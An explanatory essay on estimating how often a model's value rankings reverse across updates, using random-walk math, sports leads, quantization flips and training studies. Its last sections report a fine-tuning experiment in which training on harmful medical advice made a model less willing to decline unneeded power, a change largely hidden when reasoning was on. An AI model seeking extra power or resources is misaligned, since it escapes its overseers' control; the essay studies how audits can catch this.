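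Drift matters even more than the starting margin. If a lead of 0.4 falls by an average of 0.1 per update, its expected value is zero after four updates, and the chance of a reversal is 50%. But drift is hard to detect. Suppose a margin has fallen by 0.3 over three updates, and the first and last versions each answered 400 questions. The average fall is 0.1 per update, but its standard error is also about 0.1 because of random steps and sampling error, so the fall could easily be chance. A very large drop is more informative. The fall of 0.7 from version A to version C is 4.7 times an ordinary step of 0.15, which suggests that something in training pushed honesty down and could do so again.

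### Safe leads in sport

The same formula describes how often a team loses its lead. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, tested it on about 40,000 games of basketball, American football and ice hockey, with points in place of log-odds and the time left in place of updates. In professional basketball, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with just under eight minutes left, and an 18-point lead is 90% safe at half-time. The formula overestimated the safety of basketball leads by at most 6.2% and did much better than a popular rule of thumb.

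For a 90% chance that two values keep their order throughout $T$ updates, the margin between them must start at $1.645\,s\sqrt{T}$ or more, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the margin's change per update. If $s$ is 0.15, the required margin is 0.49 for four updates and 0.99 for 16. A margin that is large enough for one product cycle may therefore be too small for several years of updates.

The formula worked less well for football, especially college football, where small leads were much safer than it predicted. Clauset and colleagues suggest this is because the teams are often badly mismatched, so a small lead tends to belong to the stronger team and to grow. A value's narrow lead could be similarly safe if the developer keeps training the model to put that value first. But a weaker team's lead is safe only if it is large or the game is nearly over. Likewise, if training is steadily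 reducing a value's lead, that lead is safe only if it is large or training is nearly over.

The score difference in basketball also varies less than it would if each score were independent of the last. The team that scores gives up the ball, so its chance of scoring next is only 36%, which cuts the variance of the score difference by about 44%. Model updates may partly cancel out too. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and any value the update had raised would have fallen back. If updates often correct their predecessors, a forecast based on the size of single steps will overestimate the long-run risk.

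Leads of the same size can differ in how safe they are. *From streaks to synergies* (2026), an analysis of professional basketball, found that the Miami Heat need a larger lead than most teams to be equally safe. Similarly, the margins between some pairs of values probably change more than others, because developers train on those values more. A researcher with enough model versions should estimate $s$ separately for such pairs.

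### Measuring the steps

The obvious way to estimate $s$ is to take the changes in many margins from one version to the next and calculate their standard deviation. This gives too high a figure, because each measured change also contains the sampling errors of both versions. Subtracting the error variances corrects for this:

$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{measured changes}) - \left(SE_1^2 + SE_2^2\right)$$

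With 400 independent choices per pair and margins near 0.4, each standard error is about 0.10. If the true $s$ is 0.15, the measured changes will have a standard deviation of about 0.21. Using 0.21 in the formula would raise the estimated risk from 18% to 34% for a margin of 0.4, and from under 1% to about 5% for a margin of 0.8. The null test described earlier directly estimates the variance to subtract from that of the measured changes. The researcher should also remove any common scale change first, for example by using the regression residuals.

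Even the corrected figure is rough, because a list of 16 values has only 15 neighbouring pairs. If their changes were independent, one standard error either side of the estimate would put $s$ between about 0.08 and 0.20, and the risk for a margin of 0.4 between 1% and 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring pairs share values. Comparing versions that are further apart helps, because over four updates the variance of the real movements grows to $4s^2$, while sampling error still enters only twice, once for each version compared.

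Sampling error also tends to exaggerate the largest falls. A researcher who picks the pair whose margin narrowed most will tend to pick one whose old margin was overestimated, whose new margin was underestimated, or both. In the example above, if the chosen pair shows a fall of 0.5 and the average margin didn't change, the expected real fall is 0.26. Sampling error in the old and new versions' results accounts for the rest, about 0.12 each. If the researcher tests the new version again, the margin will be about 0.12 higher on average, even though the model hasn't changed.

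Kaplan encountered this effect when he trained a model on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run on seven traits, the share of answers in which the model declined extra power or resources fell by about 18 percentage points. Partly because of this result, he chose that trait for further study. When he tested it with new questions, the fall was 12 points. He notes that some shrinkage is expected when a trait is chosen for its large effect. The first estimate was also very uncertain, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points. A researcher can avoid the problem by using half of the dilemmas to pick the pairs and the other half to estimate their margins.

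### Stable values that keep changing places

A margin can also rebound because something pulls it back towards its usual size. If a developer trains every version on much the same examples of honesty, for instance, a version with an unusually small lead for honesty might tend to be followed by one with a more typical lead. Suppose the usual margin is 0.8, and each update closes a quarter of the distance to it and adds a random step of 0.15. Starting from 0.4, the chance of a reversal after any of the next four updates is under 0.5%, compared with about 12% for a pure random walk. A pull towards a tie, like the tendency of losing basketball teams to score slightly more often, would instead make reversals more likely.

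If the usual margin is small, the two values can still swap places despite a pull towards that margin. With the same pull and steps, but a usual margin of 0.2, the second value would be ahead in about 19% of versions. The order would differ between two versions released far apart roughly 31% of the time, even though neither value was rising or falling in the long run.

*Dynamics of Ranking Processes in Complex Systems* (Blumm, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2012) describes how noise affects many kinds of rankings, including words by frequency of use, companies by market value and scientific papers by citations. In its theory, each item has a characteristic score, and random noise moves the item's actual score up and down. The paper compares the three possible results to states of matter. With little noise, the list is like a solid, and scores and ranks are both stable. With more noise, it is like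 a liquid, in which each score stays near its usual level but items with similar scores swap ranks. With enough noise, it is like a gas, and neither scores nor ranks are stable.

An item's rank is therefore stable only if its score is stable and its gap to the next item is larger than its typical fluctuation. Word use, companies' market values and medical diagnoses fell well inside the stable region. "The", for example, has been the most common word in printed English for at least 200 years. Citations, Twitter hashtags and Wikipedia page views fell in the unstable region, with noise at least ten times as strong as in the first three.

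Two values that stay close in utility would swap places repeatedly, and each swap would look like a change of priorities. Comparing the margin across several model versions helps identify such swaps. If the margin keeps returning to about 0.2, another swap is unremarkable, but if it has gone from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, a swap would continue a trend.

### Answer flips in compressed models

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no direct test of whether margins forecast the reordering of values. To run one, researchers could fit utilities to one version of a model, estimate each pair's probability of reversal from its margin, and check in later versions whether, for example, about 20% of the pairs given a 20% risk had switched order. The checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B would suit this test, and researchers have already used them to trace the model's values through training. The nearest evidence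 so far concerns other kinds of choice.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can change individual answers with little effect on overall accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared several older models, such as Llama 2, with their quantized copies. Across seven tests and six methods, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy changed so little because the two kinds of flip nearly cancelled out.

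At least on multiple-choice questions with no moral content, answers were more likely to flip when the gap in probability between the original model's first and second choices was small. Dutta and colleagues measured this gap for each question. In the largest Llama 2 model, it averaged 0.76 for correct answers on a general-knowledge test and 0.43 for wrong ones. After the roughest 4-bit compression, 5% of the correct answers changed, compared with 13% of the wrong ones.

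Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived how many choices should flip. Her study covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and looks at the most likely next token at each point in a text. A choice flips only if its margin moves towards zero by more than its original size. For small changes this gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,E|\Delta|$$

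where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins close to zero and $E|\Delta|$ is the average size of the movements. The factor of one half is there because only movements towards zero can cause a flip. Among the choices with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the movements went in that direction, so compression had almost no drift.

The formula also applies to values if an update moves their margins without a common direction. Suppose 12 of the 120 pairs have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, a density of 40 pairs per unit. With an $s$ of 0.15, the average movement is 0.12, and the expected number of reversals is 40 × 0.12 / 2, or 2.4. A researcher could predict two or three reversals fairly confidently without knowing which pairs would reverse. A pair with a margin of 0.05 has a 37% chance of reversing, and a pair with a margin of 0.3 has a 2% chance. But training, unlike compression,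 often moves margins in a common direction. If it pushed one value down, the pairs containing that value would reverse more often than the formula predicts, and the others less often.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, cites a proposal by Wu and colleagues that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Proportional shrinkage can't flip a pair's order, so the flips would have to come from irregular movements on top of it. The proposal fits Almeida Felicio's even split, because proportional shrinkage hardly moves a margin that is already near zero. *Sirius-Tiamat* also describes work that counts only the flips beyond the number caused by restarting the model or grouping requests differently. Audits of values need a similar baseline, since a pair with a margin of 0.02 may change order between two runs of the same version.

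Whether a push changes a model's answer can depend on the starting margin. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a model's internal activity while it chose a number from 1 to 30. The change lowered the margin of 17 over 15 for all 18 wordings of the question, by an average of 0.28 in natural-log units. For one wording, the margin had started at 0.39, and the answer switched from 17 to 15. For the others, it had started between 3.0 and 22.9, much too high for a typical push of this size to change the answer. The researchers had picked the wording with the 0.39 margin because its answer switched, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well a margin would have predicted the switch.

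### Models with the same score and different histories

Research on political opinions in language models shows that how close a model's answers are to an even split can be a poor guide to how stable they are. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. They then trained some of the models once or twice more with different shares.

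Each model's agreement score is the share of its Democratic or Republican answers that were Democratic. Liu and colleagues called a score below 0.4 Republican, one above 0.6 Democratic and anything in between neutral. They then tried to push each model away from the party it leaned towards, even if the lean was slight. Two of their five interventions added pressure to the prompt, one changed the model's internal activations while it answered, and two changed its weights. The flip rate is the share of the model's answers for its own side that switched to the other side.

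The table gives the flip rates of 198 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with three stages of training, for three of the interventions.

| After the first stage | After the last stage | Models | Contrary instruction in the prompt | Last stage partly undone | Further training on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 6 | 38% | 14% | 50% |
| Republican | Neutral | 11 | 1% | 21% | 84% |
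| Democratic | Neutral | 10 | 4% | 6% | 26% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 31 | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 43 | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | Democratic | 12 | 6% | 57% | 83% |
| Neutral | Republican | 29 | 15% | 9% | 44% |
| Republican | Republican | 43 | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Democratic | Republican | 13 | 6% | 21% | 62% |

Models that were neutral after the first stage followed contrary instructions in the prompt far more often than models that finished on the same side but already had a clear leaning after that stage. Among models that finished as Democratic, the contrary instruction flipped 54% of answers from those that had been neutral after the first stage and 11% from those that had already been Democratic.

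The 27 models that finished neutral are the most relevant here, because an auditor would have thought them all equally close to changing sides. The contrary instruction flipped 38% of answers in those that had always been neutral, but only 1% and 4% in those that had started on one side. Among models with two stages of training, the figures were 58%, 7% and 5%, although those groups contained only two to four models each. Which models were most fragile depended on the kind of pressure, since under further training the neutral models with a Republican past flipped most, at 84%, and those with a Democratic past flipped least, at 26%.

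These results don't show that small margins are uninformative, because an agreement score is a share of questions, not a margin between two values. A model that always gives the Democratic answer to half of the questions and the Republican answer to the other half scores 0.5. A model that is undecided about every question also scores 0.5, but it is the only one of the two with small margins.

Liu and colleagues did find such differences in confidence, which they measured on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). After balanced training, average confidence was below 0.25 in models with supervised fine-tuning alone and above 0.9 in models then trained with DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. On a question with two options, these figures would correspond to splits of about 79 to 21 and 99 to 1, or margins of 1.3 and 4.3.

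Confidence doesn't fully explain the flips. Balanced DPO left models more confident than balanced GRPO did, at about 0.7 compared with 0.5. Yet under the contrary instruction, a Llama model from the DPO group flipped on 65% of answers, while one from the GRPO group flipped on 26%. This compares only two models, but it suggests that resistance to pressure in the prompt depends on more than the size of the margins.

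A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a larger lead takes more training to reverse. Liu and colleagues took 11 Llama models with scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on various mixtures of opinions. With supervised fine-tuning, a mixture containing between 40% and 60% Democratic answers brought every model to an even score, however one-sided the model had been. With DPO, a stronger initial preference required a larger majority of opposing answers. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 models never reached an even score, whatever the mixture in the last stage. The starting lead therefore helped predict how much opposing data DPO would need, but it was almost no help for supervised fine-tuning, which largely overwrote what the model had learned before.

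### Changes that give no warning

A random walk assumes many small steps. *Dynamics of ranking* (2021), a study of 30 rankings from nature and society, distinguishes slow diffusion of this kind from a faster regime in which items jump a long way at once. A language model's ranking can also jump when a provider redirects the model's name to a successor. The next step is then the difference between two separately trained models, and an $s$ estimated from minor updates is of little use for predicting that difference. A model that switches between two opposed orderings can also reverse its overall choice after a modest change in how often it uses each one, even though the strength of each ordering is unchanged.

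Even a gradual change can go undetected if the test measures the wrong thing. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions each, varying only the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then tested whether the copies would decline resources or power they didn't need, a question unrelated to medicine. The table shows how often they declined, calculated from his results, with the log-odds in brackets. The last row gives an internal measure of power-seeking, which he read from the model's activations with reasoning switched off.

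| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, reasoning on | 97% (3.3) | 97% (3.3) | 96% (3.1) | 95% (3.0) | 88% (2.0) | 85% (1.7) |
| Declined, reasoning off | 88% (2.0) | 83% (1.6) | 73% (1.0) | 57% (0.3) | 52% (0.1) | 45% (−0.2) |
| Internal reading, share of full change | 0% | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning off, the log-odds fell at every step, from 2.0 to 0.1, before the model stopped declining in most of its answers. Someone who had tested only the copies trained on up to 50% harmful advice would have had good reason to expect that change at higher shares.

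With reasoning on, there was almost no warning before the rate fell. The changes were too small to distinguish from zero in copies trained on up to 75% harmful advice, and then the rate fell by about 9 points at 90%. Converting the rates to log-odds doesn't reveal an earlier decline. The 95% interval for the copy trained on 75% harmful advice runs from about 93% to 98%, or 2.7 to 3.9 in log-odds, and includes the starting value. Part of the problem is that reasoning pushes every copy towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to show. But Kaplan points out that this can't account for most of a 30-point change.

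A change of settings can also cause a sudden fall. With the same weights, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice declined extra power in 95% of answers with reasoning on and 57% with reasoning off. If an operator switched off reasoning to save money, the model would behave very differently from how it did when it passed the test. Even a little reasoning concealed most of the change. In a separate run, this copy was 21 points below the one trained only on correct advice when neither reasoned, but only 5 points below it when both could use up to 256 tokens of reasoning.

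Each copy was trained separately from the same original, so the experiment doesn't show how one model would change over successive updates. The sudden drop at 90% is also based on only one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, although the three results agree. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, showed no such delay. It already declined extra power 19 points less often at 75% harmful advice.

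The internal reading moved early and steadily, but it would also have given a false warning during harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone shifted the reading about twice as much as harmful advice shifted it further, and the model became no less willing to decline power. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing the reading with that of a copy trained on harmless data, and testing the answers with reasoning both on and off.
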